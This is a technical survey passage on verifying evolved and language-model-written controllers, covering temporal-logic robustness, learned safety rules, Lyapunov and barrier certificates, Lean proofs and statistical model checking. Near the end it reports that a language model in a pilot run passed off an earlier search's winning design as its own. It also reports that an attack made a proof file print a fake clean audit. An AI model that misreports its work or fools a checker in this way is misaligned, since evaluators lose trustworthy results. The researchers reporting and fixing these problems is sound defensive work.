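Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues (2020), in *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems*, replace the solver with reachability analysis. Genetic programming evolves a controller on a finite number of simulated runs. The verifier then takes only the best candidate and computes sets containing every state the system can reach under it, from all permitted starts and under all disturbances within given bounds. These sets cover the intervals between decisions as well as the decision instants. If the candidate fails, the algorithm extracts a start state that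 can lead to a violation, searches for a disturbance that produces one, and adds the pair to the simulated runs.

### Measuring how close a run comes to breaking a rule

Verdier and colleagues write their requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for continuous quantities over time. Besides a true-or-false result, STL gives each run a number called its robustness, ρ. This number is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it, and its size measures by how much.

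The calculation builds up from the smallest parts of the formula:

- For a basic condition h(x) ≥ 0, robustness is the value of h(x).
- For "not", the sign changes.
- For "and", take the minimum of the parts, and for "or", the maximum.
- For "always", take the minimum over the time window, and for "eventually", the maximum.

Suppose the cart must keep p below 10 m for twelve steps and reach 9 m at some point during them. Starting from rest without disturbance, the sensible policy gets as far as 9.75 m. The "always" part of the rule has robustness 10 − 9.75 = 0.25, and the "eventually" part has robustness 9.75 − 9 = 0.75. The whole rule has the smaller of the two, 0.25.

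The fixed plan from the first section, started at 0.5 m/s, would end at 12 m if the simulator let the cart pass through the wall, so its robustness is −2. A search can use this number to rank a plan that overshoots by 0.5 m above one that overshoots by 2 m, even though both are unsafe.

To get a proof that covers every initial state and disturbance, Verdier and colleagues define a similar measure on reachable sets, using the worst state in each set. The translation from STL to conditions on sets is sound but incomplete, and shorter time intervals make it less conservative.

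### EvoPlan's evolved plans

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) combines evolved plans with an STL rule learned from data. It turns an instruction in ordinary language into a plan for a robot, then checks whether the plan's actions make logical sense and whether the resulting motion satisfies the rule.

The plans are written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its preconditions and effects. "Pick up the cup", for instance, might require an empty gripper and result in the robot holding the cup. A validator called VAL executes the plan on this symbolic model, checking the preconditions of each action in turn and the goal at the end. This is much easier than verifying a policy, because a plan produces just one symbolic run.

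A language model mutates a parent plan by reading VAL's report on which action failed and why, then proposing an edited version. A plan that passes VAL's check has a fitness of 1. A rejected plan of n actions has a fitness of 0.1 + 0.7k/n, where k is the number of actions that execute before the first failure. In one block-stacking puzzle, the first plan executed 3 of its 10 actions and scored 0.31. The second executed all 16 of its actions but missed the goal, so it scored 0.80. The third executed 9 of 14 and scored 0.55, and the fourth was a valid plan of 8 actions.

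The planner solved 98.5% of 134 simulated household tasks using Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. It solved the same share when the goals used different words from the action model, such as "heated" for "hot". Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved 44% of these reworded tasks.

We can learn little about evolution from that comparison, because EvoPlan uses the language model once to translate the goal into the action model's vocabulary, and Fast Downward didn't get the translation. In the matched setting where the full scene was known, Fast Downward solved every task, while EvoPlan with Qwen3-32B solved 90.3%. The translation also affects the guarantee, because if the language model maps a goal to the wrong word, VAL will certify a plan that is valid for the wrong goal.

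Keeping a population also didn't help this model find valid plans for the hardest block puzzles. A simple loop that repaired one plan at a time solved 88 of 100 puzzles, while two runs of the population search solved 82 and 74. The population search did find shorter plans, with an average of 1.25 unnecessary actions compared with 2.24 for the loop.

### A safety rule learned from demonstrations

The motion rule comes from recordings of acceptable behaviour. Nukapotula and colleagues use driving logs from the nuPlan dataset. For robots moving among pedestrians, they use SCAND, a set of recordings of people steering robots by remote control.

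Such recordings contain no bad examples, so the method creates some by distorting the good ones. It makes the robot go faster or crowd the person in front, for example. Each distortion specifies only which direction is worse, not where the limit lies. An evolutionary search over STL formulas Φ then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\,[\rho(\Phi)] - \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{distorted}}\,[\max(0, \rho(\Phi))] - \lambda_2\,\text{complexity}(\Phi),$$

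where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily to penalize a formula for accepting distorted runs and for being complicated.

The resulting pedestrian rule has 17 conditions that must always hold. For example, speed must be at most 2.603 m/s, clearance must be at least 0.483 m from anything nearby and 0.5 m from pedestrians, and there must be at least three people nearby or a clearance of at least 0.6 m.

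For a robot moving at 1.2 m/s with one person nearby, 0.7 m away, the speed condition has robustness 2.603 − 1.2 = 1.403, the general clearance condition has 0.7 − 0.483 = 0.217, and the crowd condition has max(1 − 3, 0.7 − 0.6) = 0.1. The minimum is 0.1, which is positive, so the robot satisfies all three conditions. If the distance shrinks to 0.55 m, the crowd condition falls to −0.05 and the robot breaks the rule. The minimum compares metres with metres per second and numbers of people, so the choice of units can affect which of two actions scores higher, but it never changes the sign of the minimum.

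Nukapotula and colleagues use the rule to reject actions in two ways. In the planning system, navigation software turns each action into waypoints. If the waypoints break the rule, the robot does not carry out the action and the planner tries again from the current state. They also use the rule to check an existing policy. At each decision, the system predicts five steps ahead for every available action. If the policy's choice would break the rule and someone is close, the system substitutes the action with the highest robustness, sometimes adjusted towards the policy's own preference.

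They tested this second use on a driving model and on two navigation policies, a pretrained one called PointNav and a simpler network trained to imitate it. Neither rule had been learned from these policies or their simulators.

| Policy | Collisions, no veto | Collisions, veto | Success, no veto | Success, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | 14 | 4 | 32 routes | 30 routes |
| PointNav | 38.1% of episodes | 18.5% | 58.7% | 57.6% |
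| Imitating network | 30.1% of episodes | 5.2% | 32.1% | 32.7% |

The veto clearly helps, with little loss of task success. However, it is not a hard constraint, because the substitute only has to be the best action available and may also break the rule, and because the prediction assumes that pedestrians keep walking at a constant velocity.

The complete system ran five simulated factory missions among 9 to 15 pedestrians, once each, and four were free of collisions. In the fifth, the robot hit a pedestrian when it met a dense group and found no acceptable new plan within the time budget. In two of the four collision-free missions, the robot came within 0.40 m and 0.37 m of a pedestrian, closer than the rule's 0.5 m limit. Checking planned waypoints cannot rule this out when people keep moving after the check. With 50 pedestrians, collisions rose to about 2.5 per run.

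### What a learned rule can guarantee

Nukapotula and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the learned rule. If the check is correct, the robot starts only motions whose planned waypoints satisfy the 17 conditions. Whether those conditions prevent harm must be tested empirically, and their own results are discouraging. The rule flagged 51.8% of 1,696 contacts with people in a navigation simulator. It also flagged about 22% of the stretches without contact and rejected about 22% of the demonstrations from which the search had learned it.

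So almost half the contacts satisfied the "safety" rule. Even a rigorous proof that a controller always obeys the rule would establish the wrong property. The distorted examples barely changed this, since the same search without them produced a rule that flagged 47.7% of the contacts. They did help the rule detect violations that resembled the distortions, raising the share of the hardest type of distorted run it caught from zero to 45.7%.

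Varying the strength of the distortions by a factor of 16 moved the learned thresholds by a median of only 0.6%. This stability shows that the method reliably recovers how the operators drove, but a clearance of 0.48 m may simply be how close they were willing to get.

The best argument for the approach is that people can read the result. Human review is one of its acceptance tests, and an engineer can tighten or add a limit. Where a minimum distance must be a hard constraint, a person should write it down rather than infer it from habits. Nukapotula and colleagues used a hand-set limit of 1 m instead of the learned rule in their tests on a real wheeled robot. But a hand-written rule still needs a plant that can satisfy it. At its closest, the robot was 2.5 cm from a person, 0.975 m inside the limit, although it touched nobody.

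### Controllers written by language models

Language models can also evolve the controller itself, written as a short program. Papers on this approach often cite verifiability as an advantage over neural networks, but far fewer include any verification.

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) write that their evolved policies can be "formally verified", but they report no verification. Their best policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, is a 59-line Python function. It succeeded in 70% of landings, against 60% for a neural policy trained with PPO, but had a lower average reward. Because it failed in the other 30%, a verifier could only find counterexamples to the claim that it always lands successfully.

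In the excerpt of this program that Guo and colleagues print, the main engine always fires when the craft is near the ground and falling faster than 0.2. A solver could prove this quickly because it is a property of one decision. Proving that the craft lands safely would require a model of its motion, which readable code does not supply. Schilling and Zimmermann showed that verification can be undecidable even for a loop controlled by a simple decision tree.

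*Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong et al., 2025) also describes its evolved programs as verifiable. Its language model uses images of a policy's behaviour to diagnose failures before editing the code. The method scores each program by running it in the environment and has no formal verification step. One of its two tasks is driving a car from camera images of 96 by 96 pixels. A useful safety property over all such images is hard to state, let alone prove.

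*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) verifies controllers for hot steel rolling. A mill passes a heated slab between rollers several times, and the controller chooses how much to reduce the slab's thickness on each pass, how long to wait and how fast to roll. A language model wrote and revised the controllers in Python. The SMT solver Z3 then proved that none of the 174 controllers ever rolls the slab thinner than the target, exceeds the limit on reduction per pass, or requests a negative reduction. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller.

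The perfect score is due more to the environment than to the programs. The simulator supplies a mask, which lists the reductions allowed in the current state, and enforces it before every step. Z3 proved that any reduction within the mask satisfies the three properties. This is a sound way to build a safe system, but the score is little evidence that the language model wrote safe code.

Properties that depend on the program's own logic were harder to prove. For 98 programs, Z3 proved that the controller never waits less when the steel's grains are smaller, and for 45 it proved that the controller never rolls faster when the force is higher. It found two counterexamples to the force property. It could not settle whether a thicker slab always gets a larger reduction for any program, because they all used array operations that the translation into logic did not support. Randomized tests on 207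 inputs found 13 programs that violated this requirement. A solver may be unable to check code that a person can read easily, and the compact formulas of Verdier and Mazo have an advantage here.

The audit tool initially produced false proofs. When it could not translate an assignment, it kept the variable's old value, and it "proved" the thickness requirement for 63 programs as a result. One of them was the best controller, which actually requests a 2.0 mm reduction at a thickness of 7.00 mm and only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. Another check compared a formula with itself and therefore passed all 174 programs. Siboni and colleagues found and corrected these errors when they ran the audit on the full set. A verifier's proofs are reliable only if its implementation is correct, so a suspiciously uniform result is a good reason to test the implementation.

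The best controller passed every safety proof but could still fail to finish its task. In a test that called for rolling a slab down to 2 mm, it reached 5.400015 mm. The mask allowed a reduction of up to 3.4 mm, slightly less than the 3.400015 mm remaining, so the controller skipped its finishing step and requested 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness didn't change and the controller repeated the request until the episode ended. It stalled in 5 of 42 unfamiliar scenarios. Siboni and colleagues give a one-line progress requirement that would have exposed the fault by requiring the controller to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows it.

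More seriously, none of the proofs covers the force or torque on the mill. Over 81 test cases, the best controller exceeded the force limit twice and the torque limit 11 times, while a simple hand-written controller had four violations in total. The verified properties concern the commands, but force and torque depend on how the steel responds. Proving those limits would require a model of the rolling process that a verifier can analyze, just as Greenwood and Song's check would need a model of the spacecraft.

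## Evolving a controller together with its proof

A proof about the closed loop, not just the controller's commands, must cover every future state, as the stopping-distance rule does for the cart. Engineers can rarely guess such a rule for a plant with four or twelve state variables. An evolutionary search can look for the rule and the controller together, and a separate program can check the result.

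### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from a target state, which we can place at 0. If the closed loop moves from x to F(x) in one step, the conditions are

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ and }\ V(F(x))<V(x)\ \text{ for all } x\neq 0.$$

V falls at every step. If V and F are continuous and each set of states with V ≤ c is bounded, V converges to zero and the state approaches the target. This property is called stability.

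A barrier function B separates the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones:

$$B(x)\ge 0 \text{ on all start states},\qquad B(x)<0 \text{ on all unsafe states},\qquad B(x)\ge 0 \Rightarrow B(F(x))\ge 0.$$

A run starts with B ≥ 0 and B stays nonnegative at every step, so the run never enters the unsafe set. The states with B ≥ 0 form an invariant set, like I for the cart.

Suppose a chemical reactor is x degrees away from its target temperature. Without control, the deviation grows by 20% a minute. The controller subtracts 0.7x each minute, so the next deviation is 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. Take V(x) = x² as the certificate. Each step multiplies V by 0.25, so from x = 4 its values are 16, 4, 1, 0.25 and so on. To get within 0.1 degrees, V must fall to 0.01, and 16 × 0.25ⁿ first drops below that at n = 6, so the certificate also shows that the reactor gets there within six minutes.

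Suppose the reactor starts within 4 degrees of its target temperature and is unsafe 5 degrees or more away from it. B(x) = 16 − x² satisfies the barrier conditions, because B(0.5x) = 16 − 0.25x² is at least 12 whenever x² ≤ 16. If the controller subtracted 2.2x instead, the next deviation would be −x, so a deviation that started at +4 would alternate between +4 and −4 forever. The system would still satisfy the same barrier conditions, but it would not be stable.

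In continuous time, the rate of change of V or B replaces the difference between steps. A continuous path must cross the boundary B = 0 to become unsafe, so it is enough to show that B increases there. A plant that moves in steps can jump over the boundary, so the discrete condition covers the whole set.

One function can certify both that a controller is safe and that it reaches its goal. Verdier and Mazo use genetic programming to evolve formulas for the controller and such a function, V, together. They require V to be at most 0 on the start states, positive on the edge of the safe set, and decreasing at no less than a fixed rate wherever V ≤ 0 outside the goal. A continuous run can't reach the edge, because V would have to rise. It also can't stay outside the goal forever, because V would have to fall without limit on a bounded set. The run therefore reaches the goal and stays safe on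 the way. Their fitness function gives the decrease condition no weight until V has the right sign at the sampled start and edge states.

### A candidate is a controller plus a certificate

In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to spacecraft, but they fix the form of both the controller and the proof and search only for the numbers in them. The name comes from proof-carrying code, a 1997 scheme in which an untrusted programmer supplies a program with a proof, and the user checks the proof before running the program.

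Two of their three problems concern a spacecraft moving near another one. The state z holds two position coordinates and two velocities. The controller is linear, so the thrust is u = Kz for a table K of eight numbers, called gains, and the certificate is the quadratic function V(z) = zᵀPz. A candidate is the pair (K, P). The search stores P in a factored form that makes V positive by construction, so the main condition left to check is that V shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 at every step. If A is the matrix that takes z to the next state under the controller, this holds when

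$$M = \rho P - A^{\top} P A$$

is positive definite, meaning that zᵀMz > 0 for every z other than 0.

Each generation has 28 candidates. Fast floating-point tests discard plainly unstable controllers, and an exact test then decides whether each remaining candidate is certified. The search keeps six candidates as parents, taking certified ones first, ranked by the quality of their guarantee, and filling any remaining places with uncertified ones. Random mutation produces most of the children. In some versions of the search, a language model also proposes eight new candidates every third generation, based on the survivors' numbers and scores. The exact test takes milliseconds, so every child gets one.

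### The exact test by hand

Let a cart be p metres from the point where it should stop, moving at v m/s, and let the controller choose the acceleration −0.5p − v once a second. In a simplified model of the motion, the next position is p + v and the next speed is v − 0.5p − v = −0.5p. Try the certificate V = p² + 2pv + 3v² with ρ = 0.9. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.9\\0.9&2.7\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.15&0.4\\0.4&1.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

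An LDLᵀ factorization is a systematic way of completing the square. It produces one number per row, called a pivot, and M is positive definite exactly when every pivot is positive. The first pivot is the top left entry, 3/20. The second is

$$\frac{17}{10}-\frac{(2/5)^2}{3/20}=\frac{17}{10}-\frac{16}{15}=\frac{19}{30}.$$

Both are positive, so the candidate passes. The factorization also supplies the proof, as an identity that anyone can multiply out:

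$$0.9\,V(p,v)-V(p+v,\,-0.5p)=\tfrac{3}{20}\left(p+\tfrac{8}{3}v\right)^2+\tfrac{19}{30}v^2 .$$

The right side is a sum of squares with positive weights, so V decreases by at least 10% at every step. With ρ = 0.8, the pivots are 1/20 and −2/5, and the candidate fails because the second is negative. This failure is due to the certificate rather than the controller, since V = p² + 2pv + 2v² halves exactly at every step under the same controller. A poor certificate can make a good controller look slow, which is a reason to search for the controller and certificate together.

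This proof shows that the controller is stable but does not rule out hitting a wall, so the controller still needs a safety proof. If the cart starts at rest 2 m short of its stopping point, it overshoots by 0.5 m before it settles, so it would hit a wall 0.4 m beyond the stopping point.

Jain and colleagues do the factorization in rational numbers because rounding can turn a slightly negative pivot into a positive one. Numerical tolerances cause trouble in practice. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) ran five existing certificate-search tools. The tools certified 19 of 51 systems by their own standards, which may allow a small numerical error or ignore a region around the target. Only 11 of the 19 certificates passed a check of the exact conditions.

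### From the test to a theorem about a speed limit

The docking problem has a hard constraint. The spacecraft starts a little over a metre from its target, and its speed in m/s must stay below 0.2 plus half its distance in metres. Jain and colleagues replace this with a slightly stricter condition that is quadratic, like V:

$$h(z)=0.04+0.25\,\lVert r\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2\ \ge 0,$$

where r is the position and v the velocity. The checker looks for a level c and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 such that every mission start has V ≤ c, λc ≤ 0.04, and h(z) ≥ 0.04 − λV(z) for every z. The last of these is another positive-definiteness test. Wherever V ≤ c, it follows that h ≥ 0.04 − λc ≥ 0, so the speed limit holds. V never rises, so no run leaves this region. In other words, c − V is a barrier function, built from the same P that proves stability.

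The search minimizes the certified docking time N, a deadline computed as for the reactor. If c₀ is the largest value of V among the mission starts and α is a constant with α‖z‖² ≤ V(z), then after n steps α‖z‖² is at most ρⁿc₀. N is the first n at which this bound guarantees a position within 2 cm and a speed within 2 cm/s. One typical design has ρ = 0.772 and N = 38 steps of one second. Even this small calculation needs exact arithmetic. For ρ = 0.99996, floating-point logarithms gave a bound of 10,000 steps, but the correct bound was 10,001.

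For the best designs, a program writes the whole argument as a file for Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every inference. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026), which builds a general library of such theorems, notes that a certificate checked this way no longer depends on a solver's floating-point arithmetic or a hand proof. Each docking file contains 19 theorems. Lean doesn't need to search for a proof, because the factorization provides the identities and a template arranges them. A companion file proves that the numbers in the theorems come from the stated gains and equations of motion.

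The theorems for the three problems differ a lot in what they establish.

| Problem | Safety | Stability | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | The speed limit holds at every future step | V shrinks by a fixed factor per step | The craft is within tolerance after N steps and stays there |
| Pursuit of a moving target | None | V stays bounded whatever the target does | The pursuer gets within a stated radius by a stated step |
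| Attitude control | None | V shrinks over one step, inside a region | None, but a bound on the torque |

Only docking has a theorem about a hard safety constraint, the craft's speed limit, and this theorem assumes unlimited thrust. When Jain and colleagues capped thruster acceleration at 0.2 m/s², they could still prove stability for 11 of the 12 docking designs they checked, but they did not re-prove that the craft obeys the speed limit. For some designs, the missing proof probably doesn't matter. None of the 20 designs from the search using GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, would command more than 0.094 m/s² anywhere in its certified region, so the thrust cap would never take effect there. All 20 designs from the strongest standard classical method would exceed the cap somewhere.

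### Certified candidates have to survive the search

Running an ordinary search and certifying only the winner is simpler than certifying candidates during the search. Jain and colleagues compared the two approaches on docking, using random mutation and no language model. They ran 20 searches that ranked candidates by a simulated cost combining thrust, speeding, docking time and final error. One version gave half of the places among the surviving parents to certified candidates, while the other chose parents by simulated cost alone. Both versions used the same starting populations, mutations and cost.

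With places reserved, 515 of the 10,120 new candidates were certified, including some in every run. Without reserved places, none of the 10,120 was certified. The starting populations had contained 144 certified designs, but all of them died out after the first generation.

Each candidate carries its own certificate, so the unreserved search may have found good controllers whose certificates had decayed. To test this, the researchers tried to compute fresh certificates for the 9,399 new controllers that passed the quick stability test. A textbook method with eight settings certified none of them, and a stronger optimizer with 20 settings certified two, using 3.7 hours of processor time.

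The other 9,397 controllers do not necessarily break the speed limit. LQR, a standard textbook controller, broke no limit in simulation, yet the same procedure found no safety certificate for it. Quadratic certificates are conservative, and another kind might have worked.

Certified controllers can also perform well in simulation. When Jain and colleagues let language models run the whole search, the newer models found certified designs with costs of 0.73 to 0.76, well below LQR's 1.31. A search guided by simulation alone drifted away from such designs, with no sign that this had happened.

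The choice of score also matters. With places reserved for certified candidates, ranking by simulated cost led to a median docking bound of 344 steps, while ranking by the bound led to 152. A search can still stall when almost every candidate fails the test. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the size and direction of its mutations, stalled this way on docking and stopped after a median of 56 of its 534 permitted candidates. Restarting it with mutations a hundred times smaller improved its median bound from 182 steps to 121.

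### Language models against classical design

The main experiments compared four language models with classical methods over 20 runs per problem. In the pursuit problem, the target can thrust at up to 0.01 m/s² in any direction, so V can no longer shrink to zero. Similarly, if an unknown disturbance shifts the reactor's temperature by up to 1 degree a minute, the next deviation is at most 0.5|x| + 1, and repeated steps bring the reactor towards a band of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 degrees either side of its target temperature. The same calculation applied to V gives the certified capture radius, which holds against every strategy the target could follow, whereas a simulator can test only some of them.

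In the attitude problem, which is nonlinear, each candidate is a set of 15 gains that defines both a controller for turning a spacecraft to a desired orientation and that controller's certificate. The score is the largest initial error, for a craft at rest, that the certified region is guaranteed to contain. Testing a certificate involves polynomials of degree four in twelve variables, so the search used a floating-point check. An exact check afterwards confirmed all 158 final designs counted in the results.

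The table gives the median results.

| Method | Docking bound (steps, lower is better) | Capture radius (lower is better) | Attitude error covered (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 152 | 0.0414 | 98.7° |
| CMA-ES | 182 | 0.0445 | 105.2° |
| Best other standard classical method | 52 | 0.0339 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.0286 | 105.2° |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 0.0296 | 98.5° |
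| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 0.0299 | 102.0° |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 0.0401 | 99.9° |
| Classical certificate optimizer | 40 | 0.0286 | – |
| Hand-tuned controller | – | – | 126.9° |

Astra and Sol, both OpenAI models, beat the standard classical methods in every docking and pursuit run. Those methods chose their certificates by textbook rules that do not optimize the docking bound or the capture radius, while the language models chose the controller K and its certificate P together. After the main experiments, Jain and colleagues built a classical optimizer that also tunes the certificate for the score. On docking, they detected no difference between it and either model. On pursuit, it beat Sol and came within 0.2% of Astra, and a finer version of the classical calculation reached Astra's radius. They conclude that the results do not establish an advantage for language models over classical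 design on these two problems.

Changing only the certificate can greatly increase the guaranteed radius. For one pursuit controller, a textbook certificate raised it from Astra's 0.0286 to 0.0452 with the gains unchanged.

On attitude control, every search median stayed below the hand-tuned controller's 126.9°. The searches started from deliberately weak designs to test recovery, and the language models wrote only about a fifth of the candidates. When Opus wrote all of them, its median rose to 115.7° and one run reached 128.2°, slightly better than the hand-tuned controller, though with slower guaranteed convergence. The same change lowered Sol's median to 93.7° because Sol kept submitting near-copies of the same design.

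The pursuit ranking also depends on a modelling shortcut, which ignores how far a thrust moves the craft during the second in which it acts. When the researchers included this movement and rechecked the best designs, all of them kept a certificate. But the six tightest designs, including those from Astra, Sol, Opus and the certificate optimizer, lost their lead because their guaranteed radii grew by factors of 2.9 to 4.7, while those of the other six grew by factors of at most 1.55. The search had optimized the guarantee so closely that it partly exploited an error in the model. On docking, the certified times changed by less than a quarter.

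### Trusting the checker and not the search

None of this affects whether a given certificate is valid. The identity for the cart is true whether a person, a random mutation or a language model proposed the numbers. Ratschan (2017), in *Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, also separates finding a certificate from checking it. Heuristics fit a barrier function to simulated runs with no guarantee of correctness, and a rigorous solver can then verify the function.

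In a pilot run by Jain and colleagues, a language model with access to the project's files found the winning design of an earlier search and returned it as its own. Because of the separation, the design's certificate was as good as before, and a spacecraft using the design would have lost nothing. But the copying still made the comparison between search methods worthless. With the files hidden, the same run ended with a bound 2.6 times as long. The researchers discarded the pilot and isolated all later runs.

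The checker itself has no such protection. Lean lets a file assume an unproved statement as an axiom, so the researchers run an audit that rejects any proof relying on unapproved axioms. The first audit read Lean's printed output. During a review, an attack made the proof file print a fake clean report, and the audit accepted a "proof" of a false statement. The current audit queries Lean directly for the axioms each theorem uses. Lean's kernel cannot check whether a theorem describes the right spacecraft or speed limit, so people still have to read the theorem statements.

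### What fixed forms rule out

The exact test is fast because the search considers only linear controllers and quadratic V, for which every condition reduces to positive definiteness. The region V ≤ c is therefore always an ellipsoid, so a controller whose safe states form a bent or lopsided region may get no useful certificate. Polynomials of higher degree do not always help, because, as Verdier and Mazo point out, some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Overly strict conditions can also rule out a certificate. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) describes a system for which no barrier function satisfies one common, convenient version of the conditions.

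Genetic programming avoids the problem by evolving the formula itself. More recent methods use language models to generate the formula. In *SLyM* (2026), a language model proposes the terms of a Lyapunov function and an optimizer sets their coefficients. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tunes a model to write barrier functions directly. Cao and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes the certificate and, where the plant has inputs, the controller. SMT solvers try to prove each condition, and a second language model attempts a Lean proof of any condition the solvers cannot settle. The system verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems.

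One of these problems shows why free forms are harder to check. The plant starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a simple barrier, B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², with a controller made of fractions. B must increase on the circle B = 0, but its rate of change contains a cosine. Two of the solvers cannot handle cosines, a third needs bounded variables, and the fourth ran out of time. On its third attempt, the language model found a Lean proof that the rate is at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

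Proofs of this kind are too slow for an evolutionary loop. When Cao and colleagues used Lean for every condition, successful proofs took about ten minutes per system on average. At that speed, proofs for the 534 candidates of one docking run would take more than three days, whereas the factorization takes milliseconds per candidate. Language models don't yet offer a reliable alternative either. Jain and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to prove 11 statements for which their templates already had proofs, and it proved none, even when given the key identity.

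The fixed form also excludes the neural networks that deep reinforcement learning usually produces. A docking controller here has eight gains, and the proof depends on the controller being linear. The same proof does not work for a neural network with thousands of weights, and methods that train a second network to certify the first need a different kind of verifier.

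## Statistical verification of evolved neural policies

A statistical test treats the controller as a black box. It runs the closed loop in a simulator on randomly drawn scenarios and counts violations, so it handles a network with thousands of weights as easily as a controller with eight gains. Its conclusion is weaker than a proof because it bounds the probability of a violation but cannot rule one out.

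### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a policy violates its constraint in an unknown fraction p of scenarios. The chance that N independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is greater than ε, this chance is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, so it is enough to choose N such that

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Any policy with p above ε then passes with probability at most δ. This is what it means to claim, with confidence 1 − δ, that the violation probability is at most ε. For ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives 458.2, so the test needs 459 runs without a violation.

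Raising the confidence level takes far fewer additional runs than lowering ε. Lowering δ to 0.0001 only doubles the number of runs to 917, while lowering ε to 0.0001 raises it to 46,050. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, although both affect how long each run takes.

The test can also reject good policies. A policy that fails in one scenario out of a thousand has a tenth of the failure rate that the 1% limit allows, yet it has a 37% chance of failing at least one of 459 runs. Allowing one violation would make the test less likely to reject such a policy, but would raise the number of runs to 662. It would also be odd for a hard constraint, since a single violation already proves that the policy can break the constraint.

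*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that many tools give wrong answers more often than they claim, frequently because they rely on normal approximations. The textbook interval is p̂ plus or minus a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), where p̂ is the observed frequency of violations in N runs. After ten clean runs p̂ is 0, so the interval has zero width and a tool using it would report a violation probability of zero. The paper also warns against recalculating an ordinary interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough, even if the interval would be sound for a fixed number of runs.

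Curcio and colleagues set ε and δ to 1% in SMC-ES, but report that certification takes well over 1,000 consecutive clean runs, more than twice the minimum. This is probably because their verifier estimates p to within ε, which takes more runs than showing that p is below ε. The classical Okamoto bound for such an estimate requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, or 26,492 here. A follow-up paper, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026), cites a stopping rule that needs fewer runs, from *Sequential schemes for frequentist estimation of properties in statistical model checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017).

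As Budde and colleagues describe it, that approach spends part of δ on a rough range for p, then uses the rest in an inequality due to Massart that needs fewer runs when p is far from ½. If b is the upper end of the range and δ′ the remaining part of δ, the inequality requires

$$N \ge \frac{2\,(b+\varepsilon/3)(1-b-\varepsilon/3)\,\ln(2/\delta')}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If δ is split equally and every run is clean, N is between 1,000 and 1,100. The papers on SMC-ES don't include this calculation, but it fits the number of runs they report. By the simpler formula, 1,000 clean runs would support a limit of 0.46% at the same confidence, so the certificates are stronger than their stated 1%.

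### How SMC-ES searches and checks

SMC-ES searches for the policy with the highest guaranteed reward γ among those that never violate the constraint. It can't simulate every scenario, so it optimizes over a finite set Σ of scenarios and uses the verifier to find scenarios missing from Σ.

To build the first Σ, the algorithm draws many start states and clusters them to select a few representative ones. It then simulates the current policy on all of Σ and keeps the "Pareto-worst" scenarios. A scenario is Pareto-worst if no other is worse on reward or violation and at least as bad on the other measure. Suppose the cart from the first section earns rewards of 90, 60, 75 and 80 in four scenarios and overshoots its limit by 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.2 m. The second scenario stays because it has the lowest reward, and the third because it has the largest overshoot. The fourth drops out because the third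 is worse on both measures, and the first because the second has a lower reward and the same overshoot.

Next, the algorithm draws random noise vectors ζ and tries each one in both directions, giving pairs of perturbed policies with weights θ + σζ and θ − σζ. It simulates them on the worst scenarios and gives each a fitness

$$h = J - \lambda C - \frac{\mu}{2} C^2,$$

where J is the reward and C the total violation. This is the augmented Lagrangian for one constraint, simplified by the fact that C is never negative here. The weights λ and μ change during the search according to how the population performs.

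For example, let one perturbed policy earn 80 with a violation of 0.2, while its opposite earns 75 with none. With λ = 10 and μ = 100, the first has a fitness of 80 − 2 − 2 = 76 and beats the safe policy. If the search raises the weights to λ = 20 and μ = 400, its fitness falls to 80 − 4 − 8 = 68 and the safe policy wins. The policy's weights θ then move in the direction

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n/2} (h_i^{+} - h_i^{-})\,\zeta_i,$$

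where h⁺ and h⁻ are the fitness values of the two policies in a pair and n is the number of perturbed policies.

The fitness function still includes the constraint as a soft penalty. The search enforces it as a hard constraint afterwards by returning only a policy with zero violation on every scenario in Σ. That policy's lowest reward on Σ becomes the proposed bound γ.

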